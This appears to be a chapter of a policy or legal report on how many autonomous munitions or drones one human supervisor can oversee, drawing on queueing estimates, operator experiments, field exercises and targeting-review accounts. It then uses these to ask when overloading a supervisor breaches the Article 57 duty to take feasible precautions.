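Clustered nominations cause the most problems. When two arrive together, the second has to wait at least 13 seconds while the supervisor reviews the first, which is too long even if the supervisor was idle when they arrived. No two nominations less than 8 seconds apart can both get a timely review. If four munitions reach a column of trucks together, three of them will attack without a timely review. Clusters are likely, since vehicles travel in groups and commanders often launch munitions together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which concerns AI agents in organisations, recommends setting a maximum review load per person for a given period. For these munitions, that period has to be far shorter than an hour because nominations can arrive seconds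 apart.

Operators can create clusters themselves. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation*, report a similar maze task in which people again did best with four to six robots. Those with eight could have left two idle, but only three of the 16 participants did. Most sent in too many and had to rush them out in the last minute, when they lost more robots.

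Supervising different kinds of systems slows the supervisor down because she has to remember which one she is looking at, what its sensor shows and what it tends to get wrong. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this reorientation time separately in their experiment, so the 3 seconds in the table is a guess. Their formulas cover only identical vehicles that work independently. The other work in the table could be a radio call from headquarters that the supervisor cannot interrupt. A 30-second call every five minutes takes up only a tenth of her time, but any nomination that arrives in the first 25 seconds of the call will be reviewed too late.

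The queue model has no term for lost situation awareness, which caused most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation. It also holds the supervisor's accuracy constant whether she is watching one munition or 12. Checking either point requires measurements of real operators. *GURU* (2026) cites field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots of different types, but the workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold.

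Small errors in the inputs can change the answer greatly. Crandall and colleagues built a detailed model of their maze task, then upgraded a computer, which made the mouse wheel more sensitive. The average time for one part of the task fell from 20 seconds to 15, and the model's predictions no longer matched the results. In the munitions example, cutting each review from 13 seconds to 10 would lower the late share for 12 munitions from 55% to 25%, because it frees the supervisor sooner and adds 3 seconds of slack. Lengthening each review to 16 seconds would raise it to 78%, as the table shows for unlike systems. A planner whose estimate of the review time could be off by 3 seconds either way cannot tell whether the supervisor will be late for a quarter of the nominations or for more than three-quarters.

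Better software or more autonomy would not necessarily increase the number of systems one person can supervise effectively. *Queue & AI* (2026), a model of human teams that use AI, shows that a tool can reduce the average human time per task and still make the average wait longer. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that greater autonomy can shorten the intervention window and also increase the number of systems one person supervises. If a faster munition shortened the window by 5 seconds, the supervisor would have no slack, and she would be too late to review any nomination that arrived while she was busy.

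## Testing supervisors under load: experiments, exercises and field use

The queue calculation did not cover how a supervisor's accuracy changes as the fleet grows or how much time she wastes when she loses track of events. Researchers have tested operators on such questions for more than twenty years, mostly with drones that needed help with routes as well as targets. Their answers range from one vehicle per person to about a hundred, largely because they counted different things.

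### What a useful test measures

Testers need to know what happened to each wrong nomination. The supervisor may stop the strike in time, order a stop too late, look at the target and let the strike go ahead, or never look at all. The last three leave the wrong target destroyed, but they have different causes. Suppose two supervisors each face 20 wrong nominations and miss eight. If the first never opened seven of the eight she missed, she was probably supervising too many munitions. If the second opened all eight and accepted them, he may have had a poor picture, poor training or too much faith in the software, and halving the number of munitions he supervises might change little.

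The same people should then repeat the test with more systems, for example two, four, eight and twelve, because a result for one fleet size cannot show where performance starts to fall. The order should vary between crews so that the largest fleet does not always come last, when people have had the most practice.

Measures of situation awareness and workload help explain the errors. To measure situation awareness, testers can ask the supervisor questions during the task, such as which munition will reach its search area next, or have an expert observer rate it. For workload, they can ask how hard the task feels, time the supervisor's replies to routine messages, or record heart rate and pupil size. None of these measures can replace a count of the errors, since a supervisor who accepts everything the system proposes may feel comfortable.

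### What the early capacity figures counted

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviews earlier simulator studies and takes from each the largest number of vehicles that one person handled effectively. It divides the work into keeping a vehicle stable, navigating, and managing the mission. Every study had automated stability control. The table gives most of the results.

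| Simulated task | Who navigates | Who makes mission decisions | Most vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone without aids | Operator | Operator | 1 |
| Small drones with autopilot | Computer, with approval | Operator | 2 |
| Drones that propose actions | Computer, with approval or veto | Computer, with approval | 4 |
| Armed drones that propose plans | Computer, with approval | Computer, with approval | 4 |
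| Attacks on air defences | Computer, with approval | Operator chooses from options or approves | 5 |
| Search munitions | Computer alone | Computer, with approval or veto | 8 |
| Air traffic control | Computer, with veto | Not applicable | 11 |
| Tomahawk missiles in flight | Computer alone | Computer, with approval | 12 |

People handled more vehicles when each vehicle needed less from them. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues link the rise to between eight and twelve vehicles with veto control, but in their own table they class the Tomahawk study as one where the operator approved mission decisions and navigation was fully automatic. They attribute the high numbers for missiles and search munitions to the fact that these weapons are fast and do not come back, which leaves little time or fuel for a person to do more than set goals. If the supervisor is meant to be a safeguard, these high numbers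 are not reassuring, since she can "handle" twelve weapons partly because she can do little about any of them.

The study of search munitions covered the weapons most like the brigade's loitering munitions. These weapons were assumed to find targets and divide up the attack among themselves, which no munition in service could do at the time.

The studies in the table also used no common standard of success. In most of them, an expert who watched judged the performance acceptable. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues assigned the levels of automation afterwards and say they do not claim a theoretical maximum for any level.

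One of the groups that arrived at a figure of four had tested four, six and eight armed drones. Its operators got into the habit of "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and at higher levels of automation the drones destroyed more objects that were not targets. In a separate model of the air defence mission, the best number was two to four drones, and performance fell sharply beyond about five. That model minimised a combined measure of fuel use, missed targets and delays. The review does not list strikes on the wrong target as part of this measure, and including them could well lower the best number.

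Findings also differ on whether approval or veto works better. In one simulation with up to four drones, approval gave better performance, awareness and trust. Cummings and Mitchell found the veto better for scheduling and carrying out attacks. Both findings can be right, because an operator who must approve every step soon falls behind when the steps are frequent and routine.

### Four armed drones and eight wrong strikes

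Cummings and Mitchell took their waiting times from an experiment that also counted wrong strikes. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes the experiment more fully. The 12 participants each ran four simulated drones in a quieter and a busier session. Participants using the most automated of the four displays had only a veto over firing.

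Headquarters sometimes removed a target from the attack list and announced this with a red message and a sound. The operator then had to make sure that no drone fired at it. Each operator nominally faced two such changes in the quieter session and three in the busier one, though the actual number depended on how the mission had gone. Operators wrongly destroyed 1 of a nominal 24 removed targets (4%) in the quieter sessions and 7 of a nominal 36 (19%) in the busier ones. The number of drones was the same throughout, so the faster pace alone had a large effect.

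The wrong strikes were more common with the veto display and with the simplest display, a table of text, than with the two in between. Mitchell and colleagues single out the veto display in their summary but write in their conclusions that the text table did worst. With three people per display and eight errors in all, the differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show which display was more dangerous.

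Observers rated the group with a veto highest for situational awareness, and it also had the best overall scores. Yet its members still let the computer fire at targets that headquarters had withdrawn. Mitchell and colleagues attributed this to complacency, since people readily changed a drone's route but seemed to regard arming and firing as the computer's job. The veto group was also as slow to answer routine messages as people using the text table, who had to do everything by hand. Taking away the firing task had not given the veto group more spare attention, perhaps because following someone else's actions takes effort.

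Members of this group correctly cancelled arming or firing 13 times, but used the veto button for only five of these. In the other eight cases they deleted the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps but dealt with the cause. A test that counted only button presses would have missed those eight interventions.

In the busier sessions, some overwhelmed operators either neglected one drone or tried to keep all four going. One man got confused about a drone's route and in effect abandoned it. It circled one target for more than seven minutes and missed the other three on its route, while he controlled two of his other drones well. Another tried to control all four and did badly with every one until he gave up on one of them, after which he controlled the rest much better. Dropping a drone was a sensible response to overload in this simulation because a neglected drone just circled,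 whereas a neglected munition with a person on the loop would go on attacking.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to measure awareness. Participants answered 12 questions per session about the state of the mission, but their scores did not match the observers' ratings. Mitchell and colleagues dropped the questions and kept the ratings. Those ratings were based partly on missed targets and on time drones wasted at targets, so they partly measure the performance they are supposed to explain.

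### Fifteen aircraft or two: Porat's experienced operators

The participants in that experiment had at most two hours of training before their final checks, and none had flown a military drone. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, tested professional drone operators with between two and ten years' experience, nearly all of it with military drones. They were tested in a laboratory that resembled a drone control room.

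In the first study, five operators monitored the technical health of aircraft, starting with five aircraft and a paper checklist of acceptable values. Checking one aircraft took five minutes, tracing a fault to its source took 13, and the operators were exhausted within an hour. The researchers then put all the aircraft on one screen and marked each value as normal, a warning or a fault. Operators now spotted most faults in about five seconds, and doubling the fleet to ten made no difference. After the researchers grouped the indicators further, the operators managed about 15 aircraft, but they reported feeling that they were losing control when the 17th arrived.

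The researchers next added graphs that showed how each value had changed over time. These cut the time to find a fault's source from 13 minutes to less than five in nearly all cases. But operators now investigated faults that they would previously only have noticed, which lowered the number of aircraft they could cope with to no more than ten. A better picture of each target might similarly help a weapon supervisor catch more mistakes per nomination, but make each nomination take longer.

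The second study tested ten operators on using the aircraft's cameras. They kept a moving vehicle locked in view 42% of the time with two coupled aircraft, one automatically following the other's view, compared with 31% with a single aircraft. The researchers then gave each operator three aircraft and three jobs: guard a building, follow any suspicious vehicle that left it, and scan a shoreline. Each scenario lasted four minutes and had eight events. Seven operators gave up before the end, and the other three finished with "some degree of success".

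The same kind of operator could therefore watch 15 aircraft for engine trouble but could not reliably follow video from three cameras. Judging whether a vehicle under the trees is a launcher or a lorry is much closer to the camera task. This result is the strongest reason from this period to doubt that an operator who can monitor a large fleet can also check its targets.

Results improved in the third study, where the jobs overlapped because everyone watched the same building. Single operators could use tools that made a camera repeat a pattern or return to a list of points. One person with three aircraft and these tools missed 3% of the vehicles leaving the building, while a team of three without the tools missed 1%. But the team reported the same vehicle twice in 25% of cases, compared with 8% for the single operator, and took 13 minutes to settle into the task instead of three and a half.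 With four aircraft, single operators felt lost, and some ignored the fourth. The teams had no agreed way of dividing the work, and teams of four talked constantly and duplicated many reports.

### Unnoticed errors with the ScanEagle

McGuire and Monarrez (2021), in *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations*, tested six operators of the ScanEagle, a small American reconnaissance drone, at the Naval Postgraduate School. The operators handled up to four simulated aircraft during emergencies that included engine failures and uncontrolled climbs. They had to decide which emergency to deal with first while keeping the aircraft apart and inside permitted airspace.

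Five of the six operators violated airspace limits once they had more than one aircraft. There was also a collision, and operators misdiagnosed some faults and missed others. They said they found it hard to deal with two faults at once and to avoid tunnel vision while fixing one. Their pupils were larger when they managed more than one aircraft, a sign of greater mental effort. McGuire and Monarrez concluded that ScanEagle operators were not yet ready to control several aircraft each.

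The scenarios were severe, since in some of them all four aircraft had a serious emergency. The sample was also so small that the 95% confidence interval for five out of six people runs from about 36% to nearly 100%. Still, tunnel vision would matter more for a weapon supervisor than for these crews, because an engine failure sets off warnings that somebody can notice late, while a munition that has wrongly identified a lorry shows a normal status.

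### OFFSET: one commander and a hundred robots

The tests with the most robots per supervisor come from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. It held six field exercises at American military sites built to look like towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* All three worked on one of the programme's two main swarm systems, led by the company Raytheon BBN. They studied that system's commanders at the final exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

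The swarm consisted of small wheeled robots and multi-rotor drones costing between about $750 and $3,900 each. One person, the swarm commander, wore a virtual reality headset that showed the town as a tabletop model. Before each mission, the team wrote a plan in phases. The commander started each phase and then issued further orders, called tactics, such as surveying a building or exploring its interior. Software could choose suitable robots for each tactic and plan their routes. According to Oregon State University, Adams compared the job to that of an American football quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments, because no single person could drive so many vehicles.

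Printed tags stood for enemies, civilians, bombs and useful information. A robot read a tag with its camera, looked up what it stood for and reacted accordingly. It might "neutralise" an enemy over a Bluetooth link, or the enemy might neutralise the robot first. This resembles on-the-loop control, but with the crucial simplification that a correctly read tag identified a fighter or a civilian with certainty. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that robots recognising real objects would make more false identifications, which might increase the commander's workload.

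The commander also had no good way of checking. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the images were poor, bandwidth was limited and robots often lost contact. Inside buildings, the robots had no contact at all. An operator with this equipment could have sent a hundred drones over the farmland without being able to look at the farmer's lorry.

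The figure of one hundred vehicles also needs qualifying. On 16 November the commander sent out 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. Later that shift, after the team had added 30 simulated vehicles, the commander deployed 103 different ones. The drones' batteries lasted between 10 and 20 minutes, so they were not all in the air together. On another day the commander had more than 100 vehicles under orders at once, but these were simulated. The largest real deployment, with 140 vehicles in the launch area, had two commanders, who split the town between them. When real vehicles were flying, other people changed batteries, watched for danger, ran the software that relayed orders and talked the commander through what to do next.

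### How the OFFSET team estimated workload

The two commanders wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded how much they spoke and how they spoke. A meter measured noise in the room. Neural networks converted the latest 30 seconds of these readings into scores for mental, physical, listening and speaking effort, and the system produced a new overall estimate every five seconds. The networks came from an earlier laboratory study in which each person supervised one simulated aircraft.

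Visual effort was missing, because the headset had no eye tracker and left no room for one. Adams and colleagues used a typical value from a model of the earlier laboratory task, and did the same for speech in the shifts when the microphone data were missing. The overall estimate was then:

workload = 100 × (measured effort + typical values for missing parts) ÷ 70.4

The highest total in the model is 70.4. The researchers counted a total of 60 or more as overload and 25 or less as underload. The noise meter kept failing. In the five shifts with any usable noise readings, only 22% of the readings were good, and the researchers replaced the rest with random values around the average.

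Overload appeared in 377 of 12,181 estimates, or about 3.1%, which is roughly half an hour in 17 hours of recordings. (Adams and colleagues give 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.) It occurred in eight of the 12 shifts, and no estimate showed underload. The estimates used one typical value for visual effort throughout, so they could not rise when the commander had more to look at, and the true share of overload may be higher. But stress also raises heart rate and breathing, which the system partly counted as physical effort, and this error pushes the estimates up.

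In a comparison of five shifts, the number of vehicles explains little of the pattern. The percentages are calculated from Adams and colleagues' counts for each shift.

| Shift | Vehicles available | Estimates in overload | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | 26 simulated | 9.5% | Indoors because of rain |
| 14 November | About 90 real, plus simulated | 0.5% | Long mission |
| 16 November | 91 real, later 30 simulated | 7.7% | Official visitors watching |
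| 17 November, 12:00 | Real and simulated, changing repeatedly | 6.1% | Network failures and high wind |
| 18 November, 13:30 | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0% | Two commanders, one of them measured |

The smallest fleet in the table produced the highest share of overload. The longest unbroken spell of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, on 17 November, while the team was restarting with 30 simulated vehicles after a network failure. On visitors' day, much of the load came from getting blocked vehicles moving, because the team wanted the whole swarm in action at once. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Adams, 2023) describes the programme's goal of launching 250 vehicles from a small area as "daunting" for this reason. The commanders' workload seems to have depended mainly on how often they had to deal with individual vehicles.

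Their own comments support this. One felt "red lined" when he could not trust the software to choose vehicles and had to pick them one by one. Once, he had to select only the simulated drones from a mixed list, knowing that a mistake could launch a real one near the safety crew. He also described telemetry running at least 30 seconds late, saying "We were flying blind." With that delay, the intervention window in the 20-second example would close before the supervisor saw anything.

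The commanders rated their own workload about every ten minutes, and their ratings averaged 33 out of 100. The sensor-based estimates averaged 47, though the two scales are not strictly comparable. On 17 November, the commander was distracted and missed a rating during a period of high estimated workload. Surveys that rely on people to report their own overload will tend to miss ratings when workload is highest.

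The trials therefore support the claim that two people who had helped to build the system could each direct a very large group of robots for up to three and a half hours, with short periods of estimated overload. Adams and colleagues did not count how many wrong actions by the robots a commander caught or missed, so their positive answer does not extend to supervision as a precaution in attack. A commander can also have a normal workload and still not be looking at the robot that is about to make a mistake, so the 3.1% figure does not mean that supervision worked for the other 96.9% of the time.

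### What newer interfaces have changed

The experiments of 2005 to 2016 gave each aircraft its own row, window or camera feed. OFFSET's commanders mostly saw groups, because software gathered vehicles that shared a tactic into one coloured unit. It also filtered out less relevant objects and swapped in a fresh drone when a battery ran low. This removed most of the work that had overwhelmed earlier operators, such as managing routes and timing, so the older limits of three to five vehicles should not be applied to that kind of work today.

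Such displays save effort by hiding individual vehicles, which is a problem when the task is to find the one vehicle that is wrong. Even in ordinary robotics, operators with summary displays often still want to see single robots to diagnose faults, as Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. A supervisor who must check each nomination has to leave the group view every time. Better software may shorten that step by showing her the right picture with the relevant background, but she still has to look at it.

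Hunt and colleagues also ran a new test of how people respond when the size of a swarm changes. Thirty-four people watched seven-second clips of between four and 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished, and viewers had to name its colour and rate their workload from one to seven. People tended to report more effort when the swarm had just shrunk by two drones than when it had stayed the same size, as if some of the earlier strain remained. When it had just grown by two, they reported the same effort or less. Neither change had a consistent effect on accuracy.

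Larger changes had the opposite pattern. After a jump of eight drones, people were less accurate than others who were already used to that number, and after a drop of eight they were more accurate. The differences in reported effort disappeared. Hunt and colleagues had predicted that larger jumps would move reported workload further from normal, yet they count the disappearance as support for a "shock" that resets the viewer, which is a generous reading of their own hypothesis. They give averages without significance tests, and watching coloured dots is very different from checking targets. If the accuracy result holds for weapons, though, a supervisor who suddenly takes over eight munitions from a colleague would be less accurate than a test with a steady fleet of the same size would suggest, and her workload rating might not reveal it.

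### Ratios in Ukraine and in American plans

Published drone-to-operator ratios from the war in Ukraine are far below OFFSET's. After Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that 117 drones had taken part, with a corresponding number of operators. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that a Ukrainian unit had used swarm software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times. A typical mission had three drones and a crew of three: a planner, a drone operator and a navigator. An officer said the job would have taken nine people without the software.

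That mission can correctly be described as one operator for three drones or as one person per drone. The second ratio counts the whole crew, so it is the one to use for staffing costs. Neither ratio shows how many people are free to check targets, which is what matters for supervision. These reports also describe what crews did but don't measure how well they did it.

American plans involve larger numbers. The second OFFSET team built a system called RISE, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) presents the last exercise as a test of whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles. *GURU*, a November 2026 paper by a software developer, describes a system that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a prize competition worth up to $100 million for software that would let commanders direct groups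 of drones in plain language. Spoken or written orders could make it faster to direct the drones, but they don't help the person checking whether a particular target is a lorry.

| Kind of figure | Example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Measured in a test | Three of ten operators finished a task with three cameras | How people performed on that task |
| Observed in an exercise | One OFFSET commander deployed 103 vehicles in a shift | That one person could give the orders |
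| Reported from combat | Three Ukrainian drones with a crew of three | How a unit staffed its missions |
| Design goal or simulation | 150 vehicles, or 200 simulated aircraft | What developers want, or what software can coordinate |

Only figures of the first kind, from tasks that involved catching mistakes, can support a claim that a supervisor will catch them. Anduril's description of many autonomous systems under one operator belongs in the last row until someone publishes a test of that arrangement.

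### People who approve targets that software proposes

A related problem has arisen in command posts, where software suggests targets and a person approves them. These people are in the loop, so a backlog delays strikes instead of letting them through unchecked. But their experience gives some idea of how long people look at a target when a machine supplies many.

The most specific account concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, from interviews with six intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he handled dozens of targets a day and spent about 20 seconds on each, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied using a system to identify militants and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

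If the officer's account is right, it shows that the reviews were very short, but not that he was overloaded. Sixty targets at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes. He may have had many other duties, or been under pressure to move quickly, but the reviews alone would not have filled his day. The officers described a policy of accepting the system's output after a sample check had found it about 90% accurate. Reviewers can spend too little time on each target because their superiors have decided that little is needed, and hiring more reviewers would not fix that.

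Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2024 that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps wanted to be able to make 1,000 decisions an hour about choosing or dismissing targets. She also reported that a cell of about 20 people using the Maven targeting software had worked as efficiently as the cell of more than 2,000 used during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, but this figure is calculated from a goal and does not measure how long anyone spent on a real target.

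In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces reported striking more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded them, said that AI tools helped his staff sift large amounts of data quickly and that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. The strike count does not show how many people reviewed the targets or for how long, and staff may have prepared many of the targets months before the war. Neither the count nor Cooper's account is evidence that overloaded reviewers caused any particular mistaken strike. An investigator would need records of who approved the target, what they saw, how long they had and what else they were doing to establish that.

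### How far the results carry over

Some of the people in these tests would probably perform worse than a weapon's crew, and others better. Mitchell and colleagues used students, cadets and officers, and offered $50 to the best performer. Hunt and colleagues recruited members of the public online. A trained crew should do better than either group. OFFSET's two commanders had worked on the system for four years and used its interface several hours a week, so an ordinary soldier would probably do worse. Porat's operators come closest to a crew in experience, but their groups had only five to ten members, all men.

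None of the tests included an enemy who was trying to win. OFFSET's tags could disable a robot, and the commanders dealt with a lot of cold, wind and network trouble, but nobody deliberately jammed the link, disguised a launcher as a lorry or shelled the building the commander was in. An enemy who knew that one person was watching 12 munitions could also put out a dozen decoys at once to keep her busy.

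Sessions were also short, except in OFFSET. Four minutes with three cameras, or half an hour with four drones, shows what people can do when they know something is about to happen, whereas Hawley's Patriot crews could wait years for something to happen. Mitchell's participants faced two or three withdrawn targets in each half-hour and still missed some. A supervisor who gets one wrong nomination a month has far more reason to expect the next nomination to be correct.

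The largest gap in the evidence concerns lethal decisions. Of the tests with operators described here in detail, only the one with four armed drones counted strikes on the wrong target. There were eight, all simulated. Knowing that a real person might die could make a supervisor more careful, or more reluctant to stop a weapon that may be protecting her own side.

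## Judging when over-tasking breaches the duty to take feasible precautions

A military can time a supervisor's reviews and count the mistakes she misses, but those figures do not settle whether an attack was lawful. No tribunal appears to have ruled on whether assigning a supervisor too many weapons to oversee breaches the duty to take feasible precautions. Anyone arguing that it does has to rely on Article 57, a ruling about ordinary bombing and the work of a few specialists.

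The most useful of these specialists is Boothby, the former Royal Air Force lawyer who argued for finishing precautions before launch. His *Highly Automated and Autonomous Technologies* (2018) covers both "man on the loop" systems and swarms. Among his criteria for accepting such weapons, he singles out the practical requirement that the attacker be able to carry out the obligations of targeting law, including precautions. In 2025 he published a 540-page study, *AI Warfare and the Law*. According to a review by van Coller (2025), *'AI Warfare and the Law' by Bill Boothby*, he considers new law on the subject probably unrealistic, so he offers factors for judging military AI under existing law.

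By Boothby's 2018 criterion, a stop button and a person beside it are not enough if that person cannot do the checking. The argument that over-tasking breaches Article 57 develops this in five steps:

1. The attack plan relies on a supervisor to catch the weapon's errors or changes in the circumstances.
2. The supervisor has too many systems to do so.
3. The people who planned or ordered the attack could have foreseen the overload.
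4. They had a practicable alternative.
5. They therefore did not take the precaution, even though a person was present.

The conclusion is slightly stronger than it needs to be. In the queueing example, a supervisor with 12 munitions still prevented more than a third of the wrong strikes, so her supervision had some value. But Article 57 requires "all feasible precautions", so a partial precaution is not enough if a better one was feasible.

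### Did the plan rely on her?

The best evidence that planners relied on the supervisor is in documents written before the attack. The legal review of the munition may have approved it on condition that an operator could cancel strikes, or the commander's order may list supervision among the measures to protect civilians. The planners' estimate of wrong strikes can also show reliance. In the queueing example, 5 of every 100 nominations were wrong, and a supervisor who reviewed every nomination in time cut the wrong strikes to 1. A planner who expected one wrong strike per 100 nominations was therefore relying on her, even if the plan did not mention her.

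Someone defending the attack can rebut this step by showing that it would have been lawful without a supervisor, for example because nobody lived in the area or passed through it. That argument should rest on an assessment made before the launch, because after a bad strike it is tempting to claim that nobody was depending on the supervisor.

### Did she have too many systems?

The law sets no maximum number of munitions per operator, so the sensible benchmark is the performance that the plan assumed. If the plan relied on the operator to stop four out of five wrong strikes, but she stops little more than one in three when supervising 12 munitions, then 12 is too many for that plan.

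Investigators would want to know when the operator opened each nomination and when its window closed. They could also replay the mission with a similar crew and fewer munitions. Her own impression is weaker evidence, since people often misjudge their workload.

The defence has a good answer to a claim of over-tasking if, in a realistic test with the same number of munitions and similar civilian traffic, the crew caught nearly as many errors as they did with one munition. It also has a good answer if the log shows that the operator opened the picture in time, studied it and let the strike go ahead. Her mistake might then have come from a poor picture, poor training or too much trust in the software. The military may still have breached Article 57, but not by over-tasking her.

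### Could anyone have foreseen the overload?

Commanders have to decide using the information reasonably available to them, so an overload that nobody could have predicted is not a breach. In *Some Legal Challenges Posed by Remote Attack* (International Review of the Red Cross, 2012), Boothby asks whether the commander "knew, or ought to have known" that the method of attack ruled out the required precautions. He thinks commanders would most likely know.

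That is a fair assumption for a weapon with no supervisor, but an overloaded supervisor is much harder to spot. In the queueing example, the supervisor of 12 munitions was often idle, so a commander standing behind her could honestly believe she was coping.

What the commander ought to have known therefore depends mostly on testing. A test report that recommended four munitions per person would be close to decisive evidence against a planner who assigned 12. If nobody ran a test, the planner needs some other basis for the number, such as results from a similar crew and weapon. The unit also learns during a campaign. A late review may be a surprise on the first mission, but by the tenth the unit can check the logs from the previous nine.

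### Was there a practicable alternative?

The queueing example allows a rough comparison of the alternatives. The first arrangement below produces 180 nominations in an hour. The others handle the same number, assuming the supervisors are equally accurate throughout.

| Arrangement | Wrong strikes | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor, 12 munitions at once | 5.8 | None |
| Three supervisors with four munitions each | 2.9 | Two more supervisors |
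| One supervisor, four munitions at a time | 2.9 | Two more hours |
| One supervisor, 12 munitions, approval before each strike | 1.8 | About 7 seconds per strike on average |

In the last row, approval takes an average of 27 seconds, made up of a 12-second wait, a 13-second review and 2 seconds for the radio link. That is only 7 seconds after the on-the-loop munition would have fired, at the end of its 20-second window. Some approvals would take much longer than the average, and the supervisor might approve too readily. Even so, a planner who decided against requiring approval because it was too slow would have to explain why the extra seconds mattered.

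To prove this step, a claimant could use the duty roster, the number of working consoles and the mission deadline. A defender could show that the other operators were already busy protecting troops under fire, that jamming would have stopped any approval from arriving, or that the targets were about to scatter. These reasons are legitimate, and much stronger than a wish to save on staff, because military considerations are part of what "feasible" means.

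### The closest ruling: Mekele, 5 June 1998

The claims commission that Eritrea and Ethiopia set up after their border war of 1998 to 2000 ruled on an Eritrean air raid on the Ethiopian town of Mekele. The ruling shows how a tribunal applied Article 57 when nobody could say exactly what had gone wrong, although the raid did not involve autonomous weapons.

Eritrea sent four aircraft, one at a time, to attack the town's airport and its defences. Two hit the airport. The other two, about an hour apart, dropped cluster bombs on the neighbourhood around the Ayder School, about seven kilometres from the airport. Ethiopia said the bombs killed 53 civilians, including 12 schoolchildren, and wounded 185.

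In its *Partial Award* on the Central Front (2004), the commission was not convinced that Eritrea had bombed civilians on purpose, since Eritrea had every reason to concentrate on Ethiopia's combat aircraft. It acknowledged the "long odds" against two pilots in a row making the same mistake, but thought that inexperienced crews might have loaded the same wrong data into both aiming computers. It also accepted that Eritrea had very few experienced people and had to use others. The law does not require precautions that are "practically impossible".

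The commission nevertheless held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions. Two of the three bombing runs had come nowhere near their targets, which it thought showed "a lack of essential care". Eritrea's response made matters worse. The deputy commander of its air force questioned only one of the two pilots, and nobody inspected the aircraft or their computers. Eritrea also refused to identify the pilots to the commission, which drew adverse inferences from the missing evidence.

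The ruling helps the argument that over-tasking is a breach, because the commission did not require proof of intent or even of the particular error. A military that keeps no record of when its supervisor opened each nomination, or refuses to release it, runs the same risk as Eritrea. Carelessness is harder to infer when errors are rare, though. Two wild misses in three runs are hard to explain without it, but one wrong strike in 100 could happen to a careful unit.

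The ruling also helps the defence, because the commission took the shortage of trained people as given. A brigade with only one qualified supervisor could cite the same kind of shortage. But the shortage would not explain why it launched 12 munitions at once if she could have supervised four at a time.

### "She did everything she could"

A supervisor who works without pause and still misses half her deadlines may well have done all that was feasible for her. That is a good defence for her, but it does not cover the people who assigned her 12 munitions to supervise.

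Boothby answered a similar excuse in his 2012 article, arguing that choosing a method that rules out precautions does not in itself make them infeasible if other methods would have allowed them. He applied the same reasoning to cyber attacks. Mapping an enemy network secretly before attacking it may be very hard, but an attacker who skips the proportionality assessment to preserve secrecy is still likely to breach Article 57. A commander who overloads a supervisor to save staff has a weaker excuse than an attacker who needs secrecy.

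Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks in June, argues that what is feasible depends on the circumstances but is "not infinitely elastic", and that a party to a conflict should not be able to create time pressure and then use it as an excuse. The organisation also wants militaries to keep the speed and scale of AI systems within the "cognitive capacities of users".

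The briefing covers software that helps people choose targets and expressly excludes autonomous weapons. Its reasoning applies at least as well to such weapons, because a person who runs out of time to check a recommendation can still decline it, whereas an on-the-loop weapon fires unless the operator stops it. However, Human Rights Watch is a campaigning organisation, and its footnotes to the passage cite treaties and legal scholars but no court that has adopted the argument.

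Boothby's reply and this one both raise the question of how far back to look, because almost any shortage follows from an earlier choice, such as last year's training budget or a decision to buy drones instead of consoles. The commission in the Mekele case did not ask why Eritrea had so few experienced pilots. A workable limit is to judge the attack by the people and equipment the force had when it planned the mission. A defence ministry can fairly ask whether the force should have trained more supervisors, but a tribunal would find that question much harder to answer.

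The alternative also has to serve roughly the same military purpose. If the enemy's pickups would scatter ten minutes after the first strike, sending four munitions at a time could let most of the targets escape. That is a serious objection to using smaller waves, but not to borrowing two supervisors from the next brigade.

### When the enemy sets the pace

An enemy can fire enough missiles at once that nobody on the target ship could review them all. In such a saturation attack, the enemy creates the time pressure, so the replies by Boothby and Human Rights Watch do not apply. Boothby thinks it is unreasonable to blame an operator for errors caused by enemy action or by anything else outside the operator's control.

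Governments have long treated this as the natural setting for autonomy. Thurnher (2018), in *Feasible Precautions in Attack and Autonomous Weapons*, cites a 2012 Pentagon statement that it had no plans for lethal autonomous weapons other than human-supervised ones for "local defense of manned vehicles or installations". Cheap drones now pose a similar problem for troops on land. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose Bullfrog, a system that tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026).

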